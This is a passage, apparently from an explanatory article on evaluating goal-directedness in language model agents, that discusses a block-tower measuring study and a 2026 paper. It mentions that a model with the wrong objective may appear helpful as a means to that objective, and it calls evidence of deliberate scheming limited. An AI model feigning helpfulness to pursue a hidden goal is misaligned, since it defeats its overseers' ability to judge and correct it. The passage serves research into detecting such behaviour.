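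The study also measured only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model was pursuing no goal very firmly or that it was pursuing a different one. A high score is ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of a system's real objectives as systems improve, because a system with the wrong objective may be helpful as a means to that objective. It also describes the evidence of deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

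The researchers could distinguish a competing aim from a loss of focus, at least with the blocks, by adding a command that returns sixteen readings at once. A model that had been trying to keep its answers short should use the command, since it would get a better tower without writing more, while one that had lost track of why the heights mattered would have no more reason to use it than it had for measuring twice.
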